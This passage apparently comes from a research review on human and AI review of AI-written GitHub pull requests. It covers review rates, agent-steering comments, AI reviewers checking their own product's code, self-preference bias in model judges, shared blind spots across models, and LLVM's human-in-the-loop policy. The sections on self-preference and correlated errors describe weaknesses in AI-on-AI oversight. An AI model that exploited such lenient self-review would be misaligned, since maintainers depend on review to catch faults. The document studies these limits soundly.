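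That error may affect other research. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers became more willing to approve AI-written changes but not human-written ones. Their human comparison used 6,618 pull requests, the same number as in Duma and colleagues' sample before cleaning. If it is the same sample, about one in six of those pull requests came from a bot or an agent.

Duma and colleagues also removed 1,127 comments that ordinary-looking accounts had posted automatically. They then sorted the remaining human comments with a fixed set of text rules:

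- A comment that pairs an agent's name with a command such as "fix" or "rebase" is agent steering, meaning that a person is telling an AI agent what to do.
- A comment that gives a command to other automation, such as "/rebase", counts as automation.
- Everything else is direct human review, from a detailed criticism to "lgtm" or "thanks".

The researchers checked 800 comments by hand and agreed with the rules on 772 (96.5%). The rules therefore separate the three groups well, but they don't distinguish a careful review from a quick one.

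### Why the two comparisons differ

The table below gives percentages calculated from the paper's counts. "Shared projects" are those with both AI-written and human-written pull requests in the data.

| | AI-written, all projects (33,596) | AI-written, other projects (23,980) | AI-written, shared projects (9,616) | Human-written, shared projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 74.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
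| AI only | 22.7% | 15.4% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 7.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human participation | 15.9% | 10.2% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Most of the AI-written pull requests come from projects outside the comparison, where people took part in only about one in ten. The projects in the comparison have at least 500 stars, so they probably have more people available to review. The overall figure is a fair description of the dataset, but it doesn't show that people treat AI-written changes differently.

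Even the comparison within shared projects is imperfect, because Duma and colleagues combined the pull requests from all of those projects instead of comparing AI and human authors within each project. Suppose people review 40% of all pull requests in one project and 20% in another, whoever wrote them. If the first project has 100 AI-written and 900 human-written pull requests, and the second has 900 AI-written and 100 human-written ones, the combined review rates are 22% for AI-written pull requests and 38% for human-written ones, even though neither project treats the two differently. Combining projects could also produce nearly equal rates when individual projects do treat them differently.

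Among pull requests with any recorded review, 57.6% of the AI-written ones and 52.9% of the human-written ones had comments only from AI accounts. Whether a project uses AI reviewers may therefore matter more than who wrote the code, since a project that turns on an AI reviewer for every pull request will get comments from that reviewer on both kinds.

However, the paper's "AI" group may include bots that aren't AI. Its AI and human comments add up to the total, which leaves no category for other bots, so a coverage report from Codecov probably counts as AI review. The paper also doesn't mention excluding comments by the agent that wrote the change. Its text says 40.34% of reviewed AI-written changes had both human and AI comments, but the counts in its table give 31.09%.

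### One person and an agent

OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 65%. Codex saves its changes under the developer's own GitHub login, as Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett note in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). A developer can ask Codex for a change, open the pull request and merge it without involving anyone else. That developer may have read every line but has little reason to leave comments for themselves.

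*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) divided AIDev's pull requests by the type of account that opened them. Of the merged pull requests from human accounts, 79.0% had no comment or review from anyone else. For bot accounts, including those of agents such as Devin, the figure was under 2%. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that pull requests without comments were similarly concentrated in Python projects. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 closed pull requests that had no comments, and developers merged 95.7% of those.

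*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests for signs that a person had asked for revisions or made their own. It found such signs in 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests but only one of 167 Codex pull requests.

Gao and colleagues also found that, among AI-written changes from human accounts, those by developers with no earlier code in the project received the least feedback. About 87% of these developers' merged changes had no outside comment or review, and merging took four hours on average. This looks more worrying because projects could be accepting newcomers' AI-written code with little scrutiny, although some of these developers may not be newcomers. The researchers measured earlier contributions just before a project's first AI-written change, so a founder who had used an agent from the start would count as a newcomer. They also counted one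 person with two accounts as two people.

Agarwal and colleagues reported who took part in merged pull requests. They calculated percentages for each project and then averaged them, which avoided the problem of adding projects together.

| People who took part | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
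| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Human participation is again similar, at about 66% and 70%. But a second person took part in 25% of AI-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that how to interpret this depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones. If the agent is a tool, the person who ran it is the author and is checking their own work.

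If the purpose of review is to find faults, the first view has some merit, because the person didn't write the code and may notice what the agent got wrong. But they also chose the task and wrote the instructions, so they may share the agent's misunderstanding of what the project needs. The second view is more convincing if review is meant to spread knowledge of the code, because only one person has seen the change.

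The AIDev data ends in August 2025. By early 2026, projects in Agarwal and colleagues' data were reviewing AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones. Over the whole period, these projects also seem to have chosen which changes to check. In projects that merged some changes without review, people skipped reviewing 69% of AI-written changes to tests but only 25% of AI-written bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share that went unreviewed hardly varied by type.

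### Fewer direct comments, more instructions

Participation is a weak measure of effort because it counts a person who writes "thanks" the same as a person who writes ten criticisms. The number of comments is a slightly better measure. The next table shows the number of human comments per pull request in Duma and colleagues' shared projects. These figures are calculated from the paper's tables and don't control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

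| Human comments per pull request | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Direct human review | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Agent steering | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Automation commands | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.66 | 0.79 |

People wrote 4,164 direct review comments on 9,616 AI-written pull requests and 4,128 on 5,574 human-written ones, or 42% fewer per AI-written pull request. They took part about equally often in both groups, so nearly all of the gap comes from how many comments they left when they took part. They left an average of 1.4 direct comments on the AI-written pull requests they took part in and 2.4 on the human-written ones.

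Part of this gap comes from the sorting rules. Suppose Copilot wrote the leap-year function from the first section and a maintainer replies, "@copilot fix this, it accepts 1900." The maintainer has found a real fault, but the rules count the comment as steering because it names an agent and gives a command, while they would count "Looks good to me" as direct review. Counting steering as direct review shrinks the gap from 42% to 20%.

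The rules can also make the opposite error and count an instruction to an agent as direct review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes a maintainer who told Devin, "Don't edit this file at all". The rules would presumably misclassify this comment because it doesn't name an agent.

AI-written changes may also have fewer human comments partly because their authors' replies aren't human. When a reviewer asks a human contributor for a fix and the contributor answers "done", the pull request has two human comments. If an agent wrote the change and replies from its own account, the pull request has only one. Duma and colleagues list "done" and "thanks" as examples of direct human review and don't mention removing authors' replies.

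Other studies found more discussion of AI-written changes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged AI-written pull requests with 2,275 human-written ones from Python projects, matched by project and period. The typical pull request of either kind had one comment, but the average was 2.24 for AI-written changes and 1.54 for human-written ones. A few heavily discussed changes account for the difference, and the count may include comments from bots. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds of human review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

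The number of comments therefore doesn't show whether people examine AI-written code less closely, but the content of the comments clearly differs. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes in the shared projects were instructions to agents, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes. Reviewers now often tell an agent to fix a problem that they would once have explained to a colleague, so the colleague doesn't learn from the review.

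### Approvals that leave no comment

Duma and colleagues count silent approvals as unreviewed because they saw no reliable way to tell them apart from changes nobody read. This is the main limitation of their results, and it may be larger than it appears.

Li and colleagues separately list 39,122 comments on the main pages of pull requests, 19,450 comments on particular lines and 28,875 formal verdicts such as "Approve". Duma and colleagues analysed exactly 39,122 comments on AI-written changes, which suggests that they counted only main-page comments. If so, their figures would exclude a maintainer who left 20 comments on particular lines and then clicked "Approve".

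Counting only comments leaves out many reviews by people. Yu and colleagues counted 16,895 formal human reviews in AIDev, more than the 11,118 human comments that Duma and colleagues counted. Gao and colleagues included both comments and reviews, and found that 44% of closed AI-written pull requests had feedback from someone other than the account that opened them, compared with 79% of human-written ones.

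Those rates are far higher than Duma and colleagues' estimates of 15.9% and 30.8%. The samples and definitions differ, and Gao and colleagues' bot detector may have misclassified some AI reviewers as people. Still, human participation in 2025 was probably well above what Duma and colleagues estimated.

AI-written and human-written pull requests may differ more in how often they are formally approved than in how often they receive comments. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, compared the two kinds in the same projects. Accounts other than the author's had commented on or reviewed 89% of the AI-written pull requests and 95% of the human-written ones, but had approved only 35% and 53%, respectively. Nearly all approved pull requests of both kinds were merged.

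Without approval from someone other than the author, these projects merged only 12% of AI-written changes but 61% of human-written ones, usually because developers merged their own work. A developer who runs Codex from their own account can merge its work in the same way.

An approval or comment from a person's account may still come from an AI. In crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, a collaborator's account posted a review two minutes after a pull request opened, labeled in its first line as the work of AI agents. Reviews from other accounts carry no such label. At Bashi AI, Manji could not confirm that people had made even the 192 approvals from other engineers' accounts.

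Hasan and colleagues examined whether code quality explained why developers merged some uncommented changes and rejected others. They ran automatic quality checks on the project before and after each change and concluded that the merged and rejected changes were too similar to explain the decisions.

About 47% of Codex's rejected changes added quality problems, compared with 30% of its merged ones. With roughly 200 rejected changes, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, unless many of them came from the same few projects. Somebody may have been reading the changes without commenting, although failed automatic tests could have produced the same pattern.

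*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 merged AI-written pull requests. Developers merged about three-quarters of the AI-written changes without altering the agent's code. Either the code was good enough or nobody looked hard enough to find its faults. Less experienced contributors were also more likely to merge without running automatic checks, which can't be explained by people reviewing code without leaving comments.

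### Review and later fixes

If people were missing faults in AI-written changes, projects should have to repair those changes more often. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested this by searching for bug fixes that touched the same files within 30 days of a merge, then having an AI model judge whether each fix corrected the original change. A person checked a sample of the model's positive answers and found that 90% were right.

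Over the same period, 3.7% of AI-written changes and 2.3% of human-written ones needed a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). In about 70% of cases, the agent that wrote the faulty change also wrote the fix.

Across all projects together, AI-written changes with less review needed slightly more fixes. The result reversed when the researchers compared changes within the same project and controlled for the number of files. A change with about ten times as much recorded review then had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. For example, if 4% of lightly reviewed changes needed a fix, about 9% of heavily reviewed changes would.

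Review is unlikely to have caused those faults. Difficult changes attract more comments and also go wrong more often. Changes with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later fix, which fits this explanation. A fault is also counted only if somebody notices and fixes it, so a neglected project could appear to have few.

Other studies don't clearly show that AI-written changes are worse. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that AI-written changes were about as likely as human-written ones to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, developers fixed bugs more often after AI-written changes, but they also added features more often, so they may have been busier.

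None of these studies compares later faults in changes that a person reviewed with faults in changes that only an AI reviewed. Even that comparison could mislead, because maintainers seem to reserve their reviews for the riskiest changes. A project could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which AI-reviewed changes a person also reviews.

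## AI reviewers of AI-written changes: how much they do, what is acted on, and shared blind spots

AI accounts commented on about 35% of the AI-written pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied. Closed-loop review means that an AI reviewer examines an AI-written pull request, whether or not a person also takes part.

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted 248,641 pull requests in which an AI reviewed AI-written code. In about two-thirds of them, Copilot reviewed its own work. Other studies show that developers adopt a much smaller share of suggestions from AI reviewers than from human reviewers, but AI reviewers make so many more that the number adopted is about the same. In experiments, a second model catches some faults that the first missed, but both miss many of the same ones.

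### Finding AI on both sides

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb used CodAGE, a dataset of public GitHub activity by coding agents from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They identified each product either by text it leaves on the pull request, such as the line in which Claude Code lists itself as a co-author, or by an account name that only the vendor controls, such as CodeRabbit's. They did not identify a product from the name of a branch (a separate working copy of the code) alone, because anyone can choose that name.

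This rule cut the candidate pull requests from 4.56 million to 2.83 million. Nearly all of those removed were linked to an agent only by a branch name. Of the 2.83 million that remained, 8.8% had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review.

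These counts are lower bounds because some agents leave no signature. The 8.8% share could be too high or too low. If all the removed pull requests were AI-written and none had an AI review, the share would be 5.4%. But a pull request counts as unreviewed if its AI reviewer left no signature, which would make the true share higher. The 8.8% is far below the 35% that Duma and colleagues found, partly because their data came from more popular projects.

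Closed-loop review grew quickly in 2025. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that pull requests with a reviewer from the same product rose from 40 in the first quarter to 57,080 in the third, and those with a reviewer from another product rose from 57 to 25,492. Many coding agents only appeared in early 2025, so the number of AI-written pull requests was also growing fast. Without knowing what share of them had an AI reviewer each quarter, we can't tell whether that share increased.

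The researchers collected only AI reviews, so their data can't show how many of these changes a person also reviewed.

### Which products review which

| Product that wrote the change | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
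| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 535 | 48 | 91.8% |

Copilot's reviews of its own changes make up 80% of same-product reviews, so the same-product figures mostly describe one company's tools. The most common pairing of different products was Copilot reviewing changes by Codex (18,114 cases), followed by Google's Gemini Code Assist reviewing changes by Codex (8,995). These pairings may reflect which tools come bundled together more than which reviewer people think is best.

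Different products may run the same model, and one product may offer several models, so knowing which products wrote and reviewed a change isn't enough to tell whether the same model did both. GitHub's public records rarely show which model was used.

Some same-product reviews may be replies to human reviewers, because GitHub can record a coding agent's answer to a reviewer's comment as a review by the agent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't describe removing such replies.

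Three of the four products compared left more comments on their own pull requests than on those by other products, and replies could help explain why. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own and 1.49 on others, and the gaps for Devin and Amazon Q were proportionally about as large. Codex averaged about 0.9 on both. A few pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference. The changes also differed in size, language and project, so the averages don't show that AI reviewers are stricter or more lenient with their own product's code.

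The median time from opening a pull request to its first AI review was 4.7 minutes when the reviewer was the same product that wrote the code and 1.2 minutes when it was a different product. The difference mostly reflects which reviewers are in each group, since Copilot's median was 17.7 minutes and Gemini's was half a minute. The 4.7-minute median is probably too low because it underrepresents Copilot. Only 32% of same-product reviews had usable times, and the published counts imply that Copilot did at most 56% of those, although it did 80% of all same-product reviews.

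AI comments usually arrive long before a human review, which typically took hours in Yu and colleagues' data. Many human reviewers therefore start with AI comments already posted, much like the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment who started from GPT-4's review.

### How many suggestions developers use

In *Human-AI Synergy*, Zhong and colleagues compared 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code. In many of them, the reviewer suggested replacement code that a developer could insert directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if someone changed the line to be closer to the suggestion than to the original and the change was still there when the pull request merged. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones.

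AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, and developers adopted roughly 14,500 from each group. AI reviewers may therefore have contributed about as many improvements as people did, but developers received six AI suggestions for every one they used, compared with fewer than two from people.

We can learn little about closed-loop review from these figures, because only 928 of the 155,397 conversations that AI reviewers started were about code from an agent's account. In those 928, 30.9% of the AI comments led to a related code change without further discussion, compared with 24.5% when the code came from a person's account. The higher rate doesn't show that anyone judged the advice to be good, because the same agent submitted and reviewed the code in 94% of the 928 conversations, and a coding agent may act on comments automatically.

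An earlier study, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* by Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), found an even wider gap. Developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. From 22,326 comments by AI review tools that run through GitHub Actions, the researchers kept 4,486 from 51 projects for the main comparison, along with 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods. They used language models to classify whether later edits addressed each comment, and the results matched human labels about 92% of the time.

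The best of these tools commented on specific blocks of code, while the two worst gave one comment per file. All the tools ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 models, which are now very old. For the most widely used tool, developers acted on 5.5% of specific comments by GPT-3.5 models and 16.4% of those by GPT-4 models. This is some evidence that current reviewers would do better, though the projects using each model may have differed in other ways.

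### Poor advice, duplicate advice or neglect

Developers may leave a suggestion unused because it is wrong, they have already dealt with the problem, or they never read it. Each reason lowers the adoption rate equally, but only the last means that people have stopped paying attention.

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of these cases, and rejecting wrong code is a sign that human oversight is working. Sun and colleagues found that about 40% of the most widely used tool's comments contained nothing specific enough to act on.

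In another 16.4% of Zhong and colleagues' cases, the suggestion was unnecessary or someone had already handled the problem. In 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer may well have been useful even though nobody used its code. In 11.2%, someone said they had fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching change.

This list omits neglect because the researchers only looked at suggestions that had received a reply. Most conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply. Some of those comments still led to code changes. Others may have been bad advice that a developer read and dismissed, or correct warnings that nobody read.

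Sun and colleagues' data have the same ambiguity. For 87% of the comments from tools that reviewed whole files, nobody edited the file again before the merge, compared with 8% for human comments. For the most widely used tool, developers acted on 12.8% of specific comments when they had asked for the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically. People may ignore reviews they didn't ask for, or may ask for reviews mainly when they expect to make changes.

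Reviewers' comments are more likely to be neglected when there are too many to read. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 7,416 automated comments on 4,532 AI-written pull requests. A language model scored each comment's relevance to the code from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.9. Pull requests with more automated comments tended to have less relevant ones (a correlation of −0.20) and to take longer to merge (0.19).

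Fatima and colleagues conclude that high comment volume delays pull requests and dilutes useful feedback. But both correlations are weak, and the researchers didn't control for the size of the change, which could affect the number of comments and the time to merge. More than half of the comments weren't instructions, explanations or questions. Some of these were status notices, so the scores don't describe only code review.

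### What happens after people respond

Adopted AI suggestions make code slightly longer and more complicated. Zhong and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a piece of code. On average, an adopted AI suggestion raised a file's total by 0.044, while an adopted human suggestion lowered it by 0.063. Adopted AI suggestions also added an average of 0.24 lines, compared with 0.09 for human ones.

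These effects are tiny for any one suggestion but could add up over thousands. They don't necessarily mean that the code got worse. For example, someone fixing the leap-year function from the first section might add a check for century years, which creates another path but makes the function correct. Individual products also differed from the average. Suggestions from the AI reviewer Greptile reduced complexity by about one path each.

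Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds in human reviews of AI-written code, a rise from 1.76 comments per conversation to about 1.97, including the agent's replies. Agents replied at least once in about two-thirds of these conversations, so people wrote an average of at most about 1.3 comments in each. The longer conversations therefore don't show that people wrote more about AI-written code.

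Some of the additional exchanges were wasted. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then told the maintainer it couldn't.

Human reviewers also asked fewer questions about AI-written code, with 17% of their opening comments trying to clarify what the code did or why, compared with 31% for human-written code. AI reviewers rarely asked such questions either, since over 95% of their comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. If teams come to understand their code partly through review, closed-loop review seems to help little with that.

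### Whether models favour their own code

If a model prefers its own code, a product that reviews code it wrote will be too lenient. This preference is difficult to measure because the model's own code may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to choose its own answers over a much weaker model's every time, and early studies would have counted this as bias.

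*Style, Not Self* (2026) dealt with this by having other models judge the same pairs of short Python programs. Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's about 64% of the time, so most of that preference was shared. Claude tended to prefer whichever program included documentation, even when judging two other models' programs. Once the researchers standardised the code's style, they found no significant self-preference.

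*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Models were most likely to prefer their own worse answers on tasks they were bad at. That is a problem for code review, because a model that couldn't write the correct program may also fail to recognise that its own version is wrong.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge code changes either in the conversation where they had just written them or in a new one. Models gave higher ratings in the original conversation, especially to incorrect code. Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect. A Copilot reviewer that starts afresh from the pull request should therefore avoid most of this bias, even though it belongs to the same product as the coding agent, but an agent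 that checks its own work before opening the pull request may still show it.

### Whether a different model finds different faults

An unbiased AI reviewer can still miss faults. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using 116 programming problems and two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in Codex). Each model solved every problem, then reviewed its own solutions and the other model's. Reviewers couldn't run the code and had to return a final program, which could be the original.

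| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex fixed nearly two-thirds of its own wrong programs, so reviewing one's own work can be useful. Claude fixed five more of them than Codex did, perhaps because it was a different model or because it was better at these problems. Having Claude review Codex's programs still gave slightly worse results than having Claude write them. Codex, reviewing Claude's programs, fixed no more than Claude did and broke more. On this evidence, a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as whether it comes from another company.

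On GitHub, AI reviewers usually comment, and someone then decides what to change. A developer could have rejected some of the rewrites that broke Claude's programs, so the experiment probably overstates the risk of AI reviewers breaking code.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced, each with five planted errors. A new Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while a second Claude review raised Claude's total only from 56 to 64.

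If the two models' misses had been independent, as in the simple model in the first section, about 54 errors would have got past both. The actual number was 65. The second model caught some of the errors the first one missed, but fewer than its own catch rate would suggest.

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one each by GPT-5.4 and Claude, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped mainly because it was the better reviewer. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because many of its reviews were in English and the scoring software looked for Korean keywords. Song also couldn't check Claude's recorded reviews against the model's original output. On the code alone, Claude got a higher combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms than GPT-5.4 did with the same instructions. GPT-5.4 did better on the tutorials and scripts.

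### Faults that models share

Larger experiments have tested whether models make the same mistakes when they write code. Their results are only indirect evidence about review, because a mistake can be easier to spot than to avoid.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 problems. For each problem, they then took the majority answer from several programs, which helps only if the programs fail on different inputs. With three programs from different models, this achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs all came from one model, it achieved less than 30%.

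Models' blind spots may overlap more as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. The main analysis used multiple-choice questions, so the finding may not apply to code. If it does, a reviewer from another company will catch more faults as models improve, but both models will miss a larger share of the faults that remain.

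In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which people separately wrote programs from the same specification. They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The programs people wrote in 1986 also tended to fail on the same inputs, so a human reviewer isn't automatically independent either. Majority votes among three AI-written programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

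Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Switching to another company's reviewer can't resolve an ambiguous request. If someone asks an agent to add a leap day "every four years" and the agent does exactly that, the code will wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year, but a reviewer that checks the code against the request will find nothing wrong.

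*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without the request can only compare the code with itself, so a reviewer from the same model family as the writer is likely to repeat the writer's mistakes. Song's results don't clearly support giving reviewers the request, since GPT-5.4 did about equally well with and without it. But Song planted the errors after the text was written, so they didn't come from misunderstanding what someone wanted. In the leap-year example, the request itself is wrong, so a reviewer would catch the error only by asking what the calendar is for or already knowing that 1900 was not a leap year.

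## Volunteer projects: scarce maintainers and rules for AI contributions

An AI reviewer can check code against a request, but someone still has to judge whether the request makes sense for the project. In a volunteer project, that judgment usually falls to a small group of maintainers with little time. Two large projects limit AI review in different ways. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, doesn't let AI tools post review comments that no person has checked. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, an AI system called Sashiko reviews every change sent to the main mailing list, but since May 2026 only people can sign as reviewers.

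### Strangers' code and volunteers' time

Unlike a company, a volunteer project can't order anyone to review code, even if employers pay some of its reviewers to take part, as is the case for many kernel developers.

The people who submit code are often strangers to the maintainers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a finding by Pinto and colleagues that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. In a message that Bottomley (2026) quotes on the kernel mailing list, Sasha Levin counted 1,902 people, about a third of all contributors, who had made a single change across seven recent versions of the kernel.

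Maintainers used to review such changes partly to develop new contributors. LLVM explains in its AI policy that maintainers often looked at anything people sent, because sending a change showed interest from a possible long-term contributor. Newcomers learned how the project worked from the replies, and other people could learn from them too because the discussions were public. Now that an agent can write a change in minutes, sending one is a much weaker sign of interest.

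Volunteers can refuse a change without reading it, a protection that employees often lack. This affects how to interpret the participation figures in earlier sections. A change that a maintainer closes unread does no harm to the code, so a fall in the share of changes that people read isn't always a loss of oversight. The project may still lose a future maintainer by refusing the change.

### Which changes get a reviewer's time

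*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey from October 2026, asked 239 practitioners how they decide whether an AI-written change deserves their attention. The researchers emailed people who had worked on established open-source projects and advertised on LinkedIn. About 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The results don't separate volunteers from paid staff. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, by the same four researchers, also had 239 respondents from 31 countries, so the two papers presumably report the same survey and aren't independent evidence.

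Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for some of the eight types of change.

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
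| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest drop was for reorganised code. Tests may not show whether reorganising the code has changed the program's behaviour, so the reviewer relies partly on the author's word. For security-sensitive code, respondents wanted an explanation whether a human or an AI wrote it. The survey always asked about human-written changes first, and the question about AI-written ones put more emphasis on human explanation. The researchers therefore treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

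Most respondents also set conditions for reviewing AI-written code. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague description that seemed to come from an AI (65%), followed by very large changes and missing tests (51% each). Only 13% said they simply review AI-written changes last.

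If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and wouldn't stay around, 56% of the maintainers surveyed would ask the person to show that they understood the change. Only 13% would close a pull request because it looked like unedited AI output. When judging whether a newcomer was credible, 82% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile.

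People may act less kindly when they are busy than these answers suggest. The paper cites an analysis by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli of 281 project policies, in which aggressively closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure. Individual reviewers may want to give newcomers a chance, but projects that receive too many poor changes can't.

On fairness, respondents mostly objected to unequal effort, not to AI itself. Of 128 usable answers about effort, 57% described giving more time and explanation to people who had visibly put in work themselves. One respondent experienced AI-written code as "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in". The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a change looks finished but nobody has explained it, tested it properly or agreed to look after it. They inferred this work from what people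 wrote and didn't measure how many hours it took.

The questionnaire also asked when reviewers would let an AI agent propose fixes for their comments, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

### What LLVM expects a contributor to know

LLVM explains in *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* that it received more and more low-value AI-assisted contributions during 2025. Until then, it had managed without a formal ban on such contributions.

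Under LLVM's policy as of September 2026, contributors can use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model has written before asking anyone else to look at it. They count as the author, are fully accountable for the change, and must be able to answer questions about it during review. If a substantial part of the change came from a tool, they must label it, and LLVM strongly recommends that they write the description themselves.

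LLVM's maintainers can't observe whether contributors have read their own code, just as GitHub's records don't show whether a reviewer has read it. But maintainers can ask why the code handles a case a certain way, and a contributor who doesn't know will struggle to answer. The contributor could paste the question into a chatbot, which LLVM discourages because it "doesn't help anyone grow". The requirement to answer questions is still easier to enforce than the requirement to read the code, but enforcing it takes some of the maintainers' time that the policy is meant to save.

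LLVM's policy is that the benefit of a change should generally outweigh the time spent reviewing it. It calls changes that fail this test "extractive". A maintainer who thinks a change breaks the policy can paste in a standard reply asking the author to justify it, without first finding a bug or proving that AI wrote the code. If the author doesn't improve the change, moderators can lock the discussion.

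The same policy covers AI reviewers. Agents can't act in LLVM's spaces without human approval, and tools can't publish review comments that no person has checked. People can still use an AI reviewer themselves and pass on what they find useful. Most of the closed-loop reviews in the previous section, where an AI reviewer's comments appeared within minutes, would presumably break this rule.

LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that uses language models to help maintain the files for Bazel, a tool that builds programs. The job is narrow, and people can easily check whether a program still builds. LLVM also bans AI tools from fixing issues labelled "good first issue". Those tasks are rarely urgent, and the project keeps them for newcomers to learn from.

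### Disclosure in other projects

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises several studies of open-source projects' rules for AI contributions. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI assistance, 74% required human involvement and 51% required people to disclose AI use. Some projects, including Gentoo and NetBSD, restrict or reject AI-generated code.

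Chen and colleagues found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. This is only an association, since maintainers who care enough to write a policy may also discuss changes more carefully. Disclosure can rise because contributors are more honest or because more of them use AI, and nobody can count those who use it without disclosing it.

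Strict handling may also keep people out. In a study of 294 projects, Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. If projects would otherwise have merged 50 of every 100 changes from these contributors, they merged about 41. Maintainers may have become less patient, or the changes may have been worse.

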